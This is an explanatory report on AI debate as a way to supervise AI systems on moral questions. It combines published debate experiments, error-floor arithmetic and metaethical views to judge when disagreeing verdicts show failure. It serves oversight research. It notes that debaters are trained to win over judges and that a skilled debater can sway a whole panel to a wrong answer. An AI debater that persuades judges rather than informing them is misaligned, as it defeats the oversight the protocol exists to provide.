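# When AI debate judges disagree on moral questions: what realism, constructivism and relativism count as failure

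## Debate verdicts, judges and the question of a right answer

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks one answer as the verdict. In training, the system that argued for that answer receives the reward, so the systems learn to produce whatever persuades judges.

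Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with a known answer. On moral questions, judges often reach different verdicts after reading the same debate, and there is no known answer to show which of them erred. Whether any of them did depends on whether they were all looking for a single right answer, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version of debate as a game. Both debaters receive the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in plain language, such as to favour whichever debater "said the most useful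 true thing". The debate protocol is the whole set of rules, covering who argues what, in what order, for how many rounds, and how the judge decides.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand, or to hear about beaches, flights or the weather in February, because two strong debaters go straight to the point that decides the answer.

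The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a liar has to defend every statement against an opponent who knows just as much and gains by exposing it. If this claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can get true answers from systems far more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge who can carry out only quick checks could, given perfect play, settle any problem in PSPACE. This is a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. They also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was correct 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and the right answer won 88.9% of the time when two opposed agents chose them. They left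 it to future experiments to test whether the claim holds for people judging arguments in words.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems, and proves that no protocol can improve on it in a certain sense without further assumptions about the human judgements that verify the debates. The protocol still depends on those judgements, and while it is clear enough what makes them correct for a sum or a proof, it is not clear for a moral question. Irving and colleagues noted early on that a reader might trust debate to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog but still doubt it on complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", a phrase which assumes that moral sentiments can be wrong.

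### Scoring a debate without an answer key

Debate judges are easy to score when the correct answer is known. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about long science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) could score judges even on disputed claims about COVID-19, because the claims were factual. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the most recent large experiment with human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used questions with known answers, about scientific and technological developments that few people follow.

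In a moral case, the question might be whether Ana may break a promise. She has promised to drive a friend to his sister's wedding, and he has no other way to get there. On the morning of the wedding, a flood cuts off the buses to a nearby village. Four strangers there will spend the night in an unheated hall unless Ana fetches them, because no other driver can. Nobody's life is in danger. She cannot make both trips, and she cannot reach her friend to ask him to release her from the promise.

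The debater for yes argues that four people's cold and miserable night outweighs one person's disappointment, and that the friend would probably agree if he knew. The debater for no replies that the friend has a claim on Ana that the strangers don't have, and that a promise is worth little if it lapses whenever something more useful turns up. In the experiment with the stories, a hidden passage could settle the question, but here the debaters and the judge may agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer.

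Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which their AI models held a stable position when the wording changed. They said they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they measured how often each debater won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) had already noted that people want debate for questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can check whether it worked. It recommended starting with verifiable questions and working up. That helps only if skill at judging carries over from facts to values, which itself needs testing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a study of AI models that rate other models' output, raises the further possibility that no single correct label exists where human raters disagree on principle.

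*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. In its formal model, the judge can vary the rules of argument and the payoffs, but not the measure of distance, which belongs to the environment. That measure can still depend on who is asking. For the question "Which restaurant should I go to?", Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring how dissatisfied the asker would be at each restaurant, so two people who ask this may have different correct answers. For Ana's promise, people disagree about what the measure should be and whose attitudes, if anyone's, it should take into account.

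Consistency is therefore a tempting substitute for accuracy, since it can be checked without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a job application. Nobody may know whether the employer should call the candidate back, but most people would agree that the answer should not change with the ethnic associations of the candidate's name. Irving and colleagues proposed warning signs for debate that can also be checked without knowing the right answer. They wrote that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end of a debate. They also noted that an advantage for the first or second speaker would be measurable.

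### Three ways for a verdict to vary

Inconsistency comes in several forms, and a single figure for "disagreement" can hide which one is present.

Divergence across judges means that judges give different verdicts on the same question and debate. For example, ten people read the transcript about Ana, and seven say yes while three say no.

A single judge is order-sensitive if its verdict changes when the same arguments arrive in a different order. Carro and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that swapping the two speeches in a sequential debate produces nonsense, because the second speaker answers what the first has just said. They could make a true swap only in simultaneous debates, where both sides write each round without seeing the other's current speech. Rerunning a sequential debate with the other side opening changes the arguments as well as their order.

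The remaining kind is repeat variation, in which the same judge reads the same transcript in the same order a second time and answers differently. AI models do this because they usually generate their answers with some randomness. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common score. People are harder to test because they remember what they said last time.

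Any analysis has to start with repeat variation, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when nothing has been altered. If a judge changes one verdict in five this way, a single change after reordering is weak evidence of an order effect. But low repeat variation does not rule out an order effect. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used an AI judge to compare edited videos and found it highly consistent on repeated runs in one order, but the win rates shifted sharply when the order changed. The judge's preferences also matched those of human viewers only weakly.

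That last result illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time, and valid if it gives the right one. Someone who always sides with keeping promises, without reading the debate, is perfectly reliable across repeats and orders, and a panel of ten such people would be unanimous. But their consistency and agreement don't show whether Ana should keep her promise. Varying verdicts show that a judge made an error only if we also assume that the same answer was correct each time.

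### Three accounts of the right answer

Moral realism is the view that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, it is either permissible for Ana to break her promise or it is not, and a judge who gets this wrong is mistaken, even if the judge is sincere and well informed.

Humean constructivism, developed mainly by the philosopher Sharon Street, holds that what a person has reason to do follows from the facts and that person's own evaluative standpoint, meaning all of their value judgements. Nothing guarantees that any particular value appears in every standpoint, so someone else in Ana's position might have reason to do something that she has no reason to do.

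According to moral relativism, a moral claim is true or false only relative to a moral framework, such as that of a culture or a speaker. "Ana may break her promise" could be true relative to a framework that adds up benefits to everyone and false relative to one based on personal obligations, with no further fact to decide between the two.

### Comparison classes and the error floor

Realism, constructivism and relativism can all accept that differing verdicts cannot all be correct if they must share a correct answer. The three views disagree about which verdicts must share one. A comparison class is a set of verdicts that, on a given view, must all have the same correct answer. Each view can then be read as a claim about how to sort verdicts into comparison classes. This report introduces the term, and the arithmetic below, to compare the views.

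The nearest precedent is *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which tests AI models for errors in areas where nobody can verify individual answers, such as chess evaluations and legal decisions. Its rules specify how the correct answers to related inputs must be related. If a model's answers break a rule, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which. For example, if rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling leaves the outcome unchanged, an engine that evaluates the two boards very differently has misjudged at least one of them. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even when it is unknown. This is safe to assume in chess, but it is part of the dispute over Ana's promise, where the tester needs a metaethical view to determine which answers should match.

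Suppose a comparison class contains n verdicts on a yes/no question, of which k are yes. If yes is correct, n − k verdicts are wrong, and if no is correct, k are wrong. Given this disagreement, the lowest possible share of wrong verdicts is the smaller of k and n − k, divided by n. This minority share is the error floor.

If ten judges split seven to three in one class, the minimum error rate is 30%. The true error rate is either 30% or 70%, and the count alone is no reason to favour the majority. If all ten agree, the minimum is zero, but they may all still be wrong.

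Sorting the same ten verdicts differently changes the result. The groupings in this table are invented for illustration.

| View | How the ten verdicts fall into classes | Fewest wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | One class: 7 yes, 3 no | 3 of 10 |
| Moral relativism, with two frameworks among the judges | One class with 6 yes; another with 1 yes, 3 no | 1 of 10 |
| Humean constructivism, with each judge answering from a relevantly different standpoint | Ten classes of one verdict each | 0 of 10 |

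The bottom row depends on the question's wording. "May Ana break her promise?" is about Ana's reasons, which a Humean constructivist finds in Ana's standpoint, whoever is judging. All ten verdicts then belong to one class, and the floor returns to 30%. There can be ten separate correct answers, much as in the restaurant case, only if each judge answers "In Ana's place, may I break the promise?" Even then, people with different values may have reason to do the same thing, which would put their verdicts back into one class.

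An order-sensitive judge might say yes when the case for yes comes first and no when it comes last. Both verdicts come from the same standpoint and framework, unless reading the debate changed the judge's standpoint or framework. Under this rule, they therefore belong to the same comparison class on all three views, and the floor for that class is 50%. The exception is indeterminacy, where no single correct answer exists, for instance because the judge's values conflict and nothing in them settles the conflict. The verdicts then have no correct answer in common, so they don't form a comparison class and the floor does not apply.

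A minimum error rate above zero shows that some verdicts are wrong, but not that the protocol has failed. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were wrong 16% of the time, and the protocol still counted as a success because judges with a single adviser were wrong 26% of the time. The source of an error matters too. The researchers traced 46% of the judges' errors in those debates to the honest debater, who had missed an argument or made some other mistake that a more skilled debater would avoid. Judges could likewise split over Ana's promise because one side was argued poorly, and changing the rules of the debate would do little about that.

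## Moral realism: disagreement among judges as error

For a realist, at least three of the ten judges who split seven to three over Ana's promise are wrong. Someone might go further and blame the debate protocol, because a good protocol would have led them all to the same answer. That argument has four steps:

1. Every moral question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone.
2. A reliable protocol usually leads judges to the correct answer.
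3. So judges who use a reliable protocol usually agree with one another.
4. So if judges disagree widely, their protocol is unreliable.

Under Step 1, all verdicts on a question are directly comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* associates realism with the view that a moral sentence has the same truth conditions for every speaker. A judge's culture or values may therefore explain why that judge went wrong, but they cannot make a different answer correct.

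Step 2 only defines "reliable." The argument leaves open how much disagreement is too much and why a realist should expect any protocol to be reliable on moral questions.

### How much agreement to expect

Suppose two judges answer yes/no questions. Each is right with probability p on every question, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

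At p = 0.9 this comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. At p = 0.6 it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. The word "usually" in the argument covers both cases, even though judges who are right 60% of the time agree only about half the time. The table also gives the probability that ten such judges split seven to three or more evenly.

| Accuracy of each judge | Probability that two judges agree | Probability that ten judges split 7–3 or more evenly |
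|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

A single split is weak evidence against a protocol. Judges with an accuracy of 0.9 would still divide seven to three, or more evenly, on about 7% of questions, and Ana's promise might be one of them. Over a hundred questions, though, an agreement rate of 0.52 would be easy to tell from one of 0.82.

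Each row with two accuracies shows a limit of the method. Judges who are right 40% of the time agree with each other as often as judges who are right 60% of the time, so agreement alone is not enough to tell good judges from bad ones. Judges can be right less than half the time if, for example, the false answer is more comfortable to believe or easier to defend. Comparing them with a judge of known accuracy would show which are better, but nobody has such a judge for moral questions. A judge known to be right 90% of the time, for instance, would agree with a 60% accurate judge on 58% of questions and with a 40% accurate judge on only 42%.

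The rate at which judges agree limits how accurate they can be. If two equally accurate judges agree 52% of the time and their mistakes are independent, neither can be right more than 60% of the time. Judges with similar backgrounds or training may make the same mistakes, which would raise this limit. But one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 48% of questions, their average error rate is at least 24% and their average accuracy at most 76%, however their mistakes are related.

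### From a correct answer to agreeing judges

A question can have a correct answer that nobody can find. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, stresses that realism is a claim about which moral truths exist, not about whether people's opinions reflect them. Smyth (2021) agrees that a realist need not take any position on moral knowledge, but adds that actual realists probably reject scepticism because they want to vindicate our central moral beliefs. Enoch likewise thinks that moral truths beyond anyone's reach would be little comfort to a realist. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues that if moral facts were independent of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement.

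To predict that judges will agree, a realist needs three further claims. People must have some access to moral truths through evidence and argument. These particular judges must be able to follow the arguments. They must also work under good conditions, with enough time and information and nothing distorting their thinking. A debate protocol can improve the conditions and may make up for some lack of ability, but it cannot give people access to moral truths if they have none.

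Enoch gives an example from arithmetic, where we take all three for granted. Joan and John, both intelligent, careful and sober, work through the same complex calculation and get different results. We would conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if we couldn't say where. Enoch argues that when two people disagree on whether the state should criminalise a drug, a realist may likewise infer from the disagreement itself that at least one of them is mistaken.

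This supports the claim that some judge is wrong when verdicts diverge, but it does not yet show that the protocol is unreliable. People still trust arithmetic when Joan and John disagree, because careful people's calculations nearly always agree, and when they don't, checking usually reveals the mistake. Moral debate has no such track record, so a realist cannot tell from the judges' disagreement alone whether such errors are rare or normal.

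Some realists do make reliability part of their view. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, models moral realism on realism about science, and he includes in his definition the claim that ordinary moral reasoning, combined with ordinary factual reasoning, is a reliable way to gain and improve moral knowledge in many circumstances. This claim about access is modest, since the knowledge may be approximate and Boyd does not think that our present methods must be the best possible. He also envisions a long process in which societies learn about human needs partly by living under different social arrangements and observing the results. Someone who shares his view could trust moral inquiry over centuries and still doubt that a judge can settle a moral question by reading one transcript.

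Moral reasoning can also be sound without persuading everyone. Enoch accepts that no method is guaranteed to convince people who are morally mistaken, because they may reason badly, refuse to listen or have an interest in the wrong answer. He does not think this threatens realism. But a debate protocol has to meet a stricter standard, because it produces only a verdict. If the judge ignores the honest debater's sound argument, the protocol has given the wrong answer.

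### Why people would still disagree

*Convergentist* realists accept that one kind of moral disagreement would be a problem for realism, but deny that the disagreements we observe are of that kind. The term comes from *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation that criticises two of their explanations. Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, holds that people could in principle resolve genuine moral disputes through coherentist reasoning, which means adjusting their moral and factual beliefs until they support one another. Brink's claim sets no time limit, so it is compatible with a great deal of disagreement after an hour of debate.

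Russ Shafer-Landau, another realist, is more cautious. According to Enoch, he suggests we may have no good reason to affirm or deny that two people could disagree morally without either reasoning badly. Shafer-Landau and Brink also hold that a moral belief can be justified even if some people who reason without fault would not share it. On this view, a protocol could be reliable even if some blameless judges never accepted the right answer, but not if most judges were like that.

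Factual error is the explanation that fits debate best, because an opponent can correct it. Boyd believes that almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues would disappear if people agreed on all non-moral matters, including religious ones. In Ana's case, one debater claimed that the friend would probably release her from the promise if he knew about the flood. Two judges with the same moral principles could give different verdicts because only one believes this claim.

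Enoch doubts that agreement on the facts would resolve so much moral disagreement. He finds it very unlikely that a Nazi would come to support human rights after learning that pain and humiliation affect Jews just as they affect "Aryans", and he advises realists not to rely on the idea that every moral dispute is really a factual one. Once a debate has settled the facts, judges' verdicts should come much closer together if Boyd is right, but a substantial part of the divergence will remain if Enoch is.

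Enoch prefers to explain much of the remaining disagreement by self-interest. His example is the argument by the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is easy to understand why hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing means either giving up most of one's belongings or admitting to being a terrible person. Enoch points out that people's moral views tend to favour their own interests, so it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. Boyd similarly traces the doctrine of the divine right of kings to the interests of kings and aristocrats.

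This explanation predicts that judges with nothing at stake will agree more than judges with opposing interests. It also implies that agreement can come from a shared interest. If every judge of a debate about famine relief has a comfortable income, they may all reject Singer's conclusion for the same bad reason.

Cultural differences can sustain disagreement even when neither side is hopelessly wrong. Boyd thinks that each moral tradition must contain some approximation to the truth, but traditions may have started from different parts of it and been distorted in different ways. A protocol with judges from two traditions might therefore fail on a question because the ideas and methods they currently share can't settle it, even though it has an answer that either tradition might eventually discover.

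### Ties, vagueness and hard cases

Realists can also say that some moral questions have no definite answer. In Boyd's theory, "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet important human needs and that, in normal life, tend to support one another. When these goods conflict, as they often do in philosophers' thought experiments, there may be no fact about which option is better. Boyd uses the goods' tendency to occur together to explain why the main ethical theories agree about almost all real cases. The theories weigh the goods differently, but the weights rarely matter when the goods occur together.

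Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, defends a different kind of agreement between theories. He argues that Kant's principle of acting on universal laws, once revised, supports rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results. He claims the same of a revised version of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If he is right, judges who start from rival theories have less reason to reach different verdicts than they may think. But his argument concerns the best versions of the theories, and people who judge debates may hold cruder ones or apply them badly. *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* reads Parfit's result differently, as a case in which agreement about what to do leaves open which theory is correct. That question would not matter much in a debate where judges choose only an answer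 and need not agree on the reasons.

If Boyd's account is correct, judges will diverge more on moral dilemmas than on everyday moral questions, so dilemmas would be a poor guide to how well the protocol handles ordinary questions. But realists need to use this explanation sparingly. Enoch notes that if the permissibility of abortion is truly indeterminate, then both those who think it definitely permissible and those who think it definitely wrong are mistaken. More people are then in error than if one side were right. And if most serious moral disputes were indeterminate, realists would have few definite moral truths left to defend.

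If the reasons for keeping the promise and for fetching the strangers were exactly equal, "Which should Ana do?" would have no single answer, but the answer to "May Ana break her promise?" would be "yes", since either choice would be permissible. Vagueness differs from a tie because it could affect the second question as well. There may be no sharp line at which other people's discomfort becomes serious enough to override a promise, and Ana's case could be borderline. A ballot with only "yes" and "no" would then offer no correct option, and a split would not be evidence of the judges' skill or lack of it.

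None of these explanations fits moral philosophers well, since they have spent their careers on the arguments and still disagree. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, calls their disagreement even more compelling evidence than disagreement among the general public, but goes on to argue that it does not support anti-realism. Choosing expert judges for a debate protocol may therefore not be enough to make them agree.

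### Michael Smith on rational agreement

Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) connects moral truth to agreement more tightly than Boyd or Enoch does. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out and criticises this view. Smith imagines fully rational agents who have every relevant true belief and no false ones, deliberate correctly, have coherent desires, and are not suffering from something like depression. He claims that people have reasons for action only if all such agents would end up with the same desires, and he is fairly confident that they would.

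People can share the same desires without sharing the same tastes. Smith prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. He treats a preference of this sort as part of a person's circumstances. Sobel uses a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to argue that this is not enough. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. He calls this second kind of preference an ideal. Sobel argues that, for Smith to be right, fully rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and also share those ideals. He thinks Smith gives no adequate reason to expect this.

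Smith's view is close to realism because no one's actual desires settle what is right, but moral truth still depends on the desires that people would have if they were fully rational. For Boyd and Enoch, a lone dissenter can be wrong, but on Smith's account there would be no correct answer if even one fully rational agent wanted something else. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* calls this condition "deceptively strong" because it requires unanimity.

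No actual judge has every relevant true belief, so a split over Ana's promise is weak evidence about fully rational agents. But if judges became better informed and more coherent and their verdicts stayed just as far apart, Smith would have to take seriously the possibility that no answer exists, while Boyd or Enoch could keep looking for the mistake. Smith has since revised part of his position. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says his earlier book was wrong about whether reason can criticise our intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake), and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

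### Finding and repairing the fault

When judges disagree, a realist can look for the fault in the debaters, the judges, the question or the length of the debate, and each kind of fault needs a different fix.

The debaters may have argued badly, as honest debaters sometimes did in Michael and colleagues' experiment. A debater defending Ana's promise might forget to mention that her friend has no other way to reach the wedding. To check, researchers could have the two debaters swap sides and argue the case again before new judges. If the same debater wins from both sides, the verdict depends on the debaters' skill, and researchers can fix this by training the weaker debater or matching debaters of similar strength.

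The judges may have misunderstood the transcript or had a stake in the answer, so researchers can test comprehension and choose judges with nothing to gain. They might also check how well a judge understands how each choice would affect people. Boyd argues that people normally rely on sympathy to recognise how well or badly others are doing, so someone who lacks it will tend to judge moral matters less well. He allows that a non-human system might manage without sympathy by using a good theory of human psychology. A realist who accepts this could use an AI judge, but would want evidence that it can predict how the friend and the four strangers would feel. Removing judges simply because they dissent would raise agreement even if the dissenters were right, so it would not fix the problem.

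Judges may disagree because the debate was too short. Asking them for a provisional verdict after every round would show whether they are still changing their minds. If their verdicts are moving closer together when the debate ends, a longer debate may be enough. If the verdicts stopped changing several rounds earlier and the judges are still divided, more rounds are unlikely to help.

The question may be unclear, or the judges may be answering different questions. The organisers could state whether the friend would release Ana from her promise, separate "may" from "should", and add "there is no definite answer" to the ballot. They might also need to explain that the judges are looking for a single correct answer, because many people do not approach moral questions that way. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) describes a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues in which most participants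 classed the acceptability of early abortion as a moral issue, but only 15% of responses treated it as an objective one. The figure was between 60% and 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. A judge who thinks that both sides can be right about abortion may vote for the better speaker or follow a personal preference.

A realist should choose these repairs before seeing the results. Enoch's argument allows a realist to infer from disagreement alone that someone made a mistake, without knowing what it was. That is a fair reply to someone who uses disagreement to attack realism. But a realist who used the argument to evaluate a protocol could excuse any result by supposing that the judges had another unseen flaw.

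Suppose the designers of a protocol claim that its judges are right 90% of the time. They make the repairs and run the debates on a hundred new questions, including some that any realist would expect to have a definite answer, such as whether Ana may break her promise because she would rather stay in bed. If the judges' mistakes are independent, two judges should agree on about 82 of the hundred.

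If the judges still agree on only about 52, the protocol has failed by its designers' standard. Judges who agree so rarely cannot be right 90% of the time, even if their mistakes are correlated. If almost all the splits occur in dilemmas, the designers can argue that those questions have no definite answer and limit their claim to ordinary cases. They cannot argue this if the judges also split over whether Ana may stay in bed. The protocol has also failed if, after training, the judges still side with the more skilled debater when the two debaters swap sides, however often the judges agree with each other.

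Disagreement may increase during the repairs because the judges are becoming more accurate. If judges who grew up in a slaveholding society answer only 20% of questions about slavery correctly, any two of them agree 68% of the time. As better debates raise their accuracy to 50%, agreement falls to 50%, and it returns to 68% only when their accuracy reaches 80%. Someone who stopped the repairs at 50% accuracy because disagreement had increased would be abandoning a protocol that was working.

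## Humean constructivism: correct answers that depend on a person's values

A realist measures every judge against the same answer. If Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is right, two judges could follow every argument in the debate about Ana's promise, reach opposite conclusions about what they would have reason to do in her place, and both be right.

Street holds people to the standard of their own values, and people often misjudge what those values imply, so a judge's sincere verdict can still be wrong. To show that it is wrong, we have to look at what that judge values, and the other judges' votes may provide very little evidence.

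### What makes something a reason

On Street's 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact X is a reason for a person A to do Y if the judgement "X is a reason for A to do Y" withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons. Reasons are therefore always relative to a person. In Hopster's example, hearing a Prince song gives Johnny a reason to turn up the volume but gives Jackie none.

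*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, uses an example to explain what Street means by scrutiny. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that flying is the only way to do it. Street thinks she cannot also judge, with all this clearly in mind, that she has no reason to board a plane. If flying is the only way but the woman doesn't know it, Street thinks the woman still has a reason to board, because her goal and the facts together give her one.

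A person's judgements can also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chilli contains peanuts. Street resolves such conflicts in favour of the deeper judgement. Depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgement and how central it is among all her judgements.

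*Applications in Metaethics* objects that this rule is not neutral, since someone could deny that depth should decide. Street replies that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that Beth should, in an important sense, be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. The handout argues that this reply is unconvincing because it relies on a further normative assumption, that a person's identity determines her reasons. The dispute affects Ana's case because most judges will value both keeping promises and sparing people a miserable night, so what they would have reason to do in her place depends on how these values weigh against each other. A different rule for weighing them could reverse the answer, and if neither value is deeper, a judge's standpoint may not settle the question.

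For a Humean constructivist, the correct answer to "What does this person have most reason to do?" is a function c(V, F) of the person's standpoint V and the facts of the situation F. For a realist it is c(F), although F may include facts about people's attitudes, such as how much the friend wants to reach the wedding.

The formula does not include the debate, so the right answer for a constructivist is not simply whatever a well-run debate produces. Philosophers have often defined constructivism by a procedure, but Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, calls that definition inadequate and proposes one based on the practical standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, retell her comparison with baseball. If a runner slides into second base before a fielder catches the ball, he is safe because of the rules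 and what happened on the field, not because an ideal umpire would call him safe. A debate verdict is like an umpire's call, which can be wrong even if the procedure was fair. Unlike baseball players, though, people may each have different rules.

### Korsgaard's argument for convergence

Kantian constructivists also believe that moral truths depend on agents' standpoints, but they think some moral conclusions follow from every agent's standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out Christine Korsgaard's argument for this.

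People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer partly by thinking about roles they identify with. Guy values himself as a music teacher, an American citizen and Robert's best friend, and each role gives him obligations as long as he endorses it on reflection. When he chooses his goals this way, he treats his own rational choice as able to make a goal valuable. Korsgaard concludes that he must value his capacity for rational choice, which she calls his humanity. She then argues, in a line Baker quotes in an essay on her, that valuing humanity in oneself "rationally requires valuing it in the persons of others". If the argument works, anyone who values anything is committed to valuing everyone's humanity.

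A Mafioso may sincerely believe that loyalty to his organisation justifies what he does. Korsgaard replies that no universal principle could coherently justify it, so he fails by a standard he already accepts in valuing anything at all. A debater could try to lead him from his own commitments to the value of humanity, which he denies. Kantian constructivism thus predicts that judges will converge as they become more coherent. Where the value of humanity settles a question, all their verdicts belong to one comparison class, as they do for a realist.

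Korsgaard's argument may not settle Ana's question. One debater can appeal to the humanity of the friend who relied on Ana's word, and the other to the humanity of the four people in an unheated hall. Even if the argument is sound, judges who accept it might agree about the Mafioso and still disagree about the promise.

Street denies that any such value follows from every standpoint. In a passage that Guardo quotes, she writes that similarities in people's reasons depend on "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances". On her view, two coherent judges who agree do so because they happened to start from similar values in similar circumstances. Street herself draws the contrast with Korsgaard this way, but *Applications in Metaethics* argues that she misreads Korsgaard.

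Street has made one exception, holding that constructivism itself follows from every standpoint, because anyone who considers the evolutionary origins of human values has conclusive reason to give up realism. Guardo argues that this exception is inconsistent with Street's constructivism about reasons for belief. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts conclusions that her other beliefs make very likely, but not when a conclusion would make her severely depressed. Street's argument would give Shannon no reason to give up realism. Even in a debate about facts, an honest debater could prove a point to everyone else and still give a judge like Shannon no reason to believe it. Guardo accepts that the realists Street is arguing with are not like Shannon.

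### How Laura can be wrong about the tuna

Hopster argues that people can be mistaken even if their values aren't guaranteed to match anyone else's. Hopster's example is Laura, who thinks that the bluefin tuna in a dish is a reason to order it.

Laura may not know that bluefin tuna is endangered. When she finds out, she readily agrees that she has reason not to order it. Hopster assumes that she cared all along about having the relevant facts, so she was wrong by her own standards before she learned this one.

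Laura could also believe that people shouldn't order endangered species, and know that bluefin tuna is endangered, but not think about it when she orders.

Or perhaps she has never asked herself whether to order tuna. Her parents regularly ordered it, and she took it for granted that it was a good choice. Hopster argues that she may be mistaken here too, if she values being the sort of person who considers reasons beyond the familiar ones. She could reasonably have thought of the reason against ordering tuna, and by her own standards she should have.

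Hopster's test for all of these is to ask what Laura would judge if she were ideally coherent, imaginative and informed about the relevant facts. Her actual judgement is correct if it matches that one. The test is less secure for imagination than for coherence, because it relies on Laura wanting to be imaginative. If she saw no value in questioning her habits, she would not be making a mistake by leaving them alone, and a debater who showed her a new way of looking at tuna would not be correcting an error.

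Judges can make the same mistakes about Ana's promise. Suppose the organisers ask each judge what they would have most reason to do in Ana's place. Ruth believes that a promise must be kept unless the person who received it agrees to release the promiser or breaking it would save a life. She skims the transcript, assumes that the strangers might freeze to death, and votes in favour of breaking the promise. When a debater points out that nobody's life is in danger, she realises that her own principle supports keeping it.

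Omar learns the same fact. He thinks promises matter only because keeping them usually makes people better off, and he still believes four miserable nights are worse than one missed wedding, so he votes to break the promise. If Ruth's and Omar's verdicts also fit everything else they value, both are correct.

### What a debate can do for a judge

If Street is right, a debate is useful because it helps a judge work out what already follows from her values. The true statements an honest debater offers for one side should therefore also be the ones that matter given those values. This means a single transcript may serve one judge well and another badly. The point about the danger to life was decisive for Ruth but irrelevant to Omar, who might have needed to hear how much the friend would suffer from missing the wedding.

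A debate that makes judges agree may therefore have misled some of them. Suppose ten judges each say what they would have most reason to do in Ana's place. Six have values that support breaking the promise, and four have values that support keeping it. If every judge answers correctly, the panel splits six to four. If a skilled debater persuades all ten to favor breaking the promise, the four whose values support keeping it are wrong, but a realist would see no sign of error in their agreement.

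More generally, suppose the standpoints of t judges support yes and k judges vote yes. At least |k − t| of the verdicts must be wrong. In the unanimous case this is |10 − 6| = 4. When k and t are equal, the minimum is zero, but the number of errors can be much higher. All four judges whose values support keeping the promise might vote to break it, while four of the other six vote to keep it. The panel would still split six to four, with eight of its ten members wrong. To tell this panel from one with no errors, we would need to know which judges hold which values, which the vote count doesn't show.

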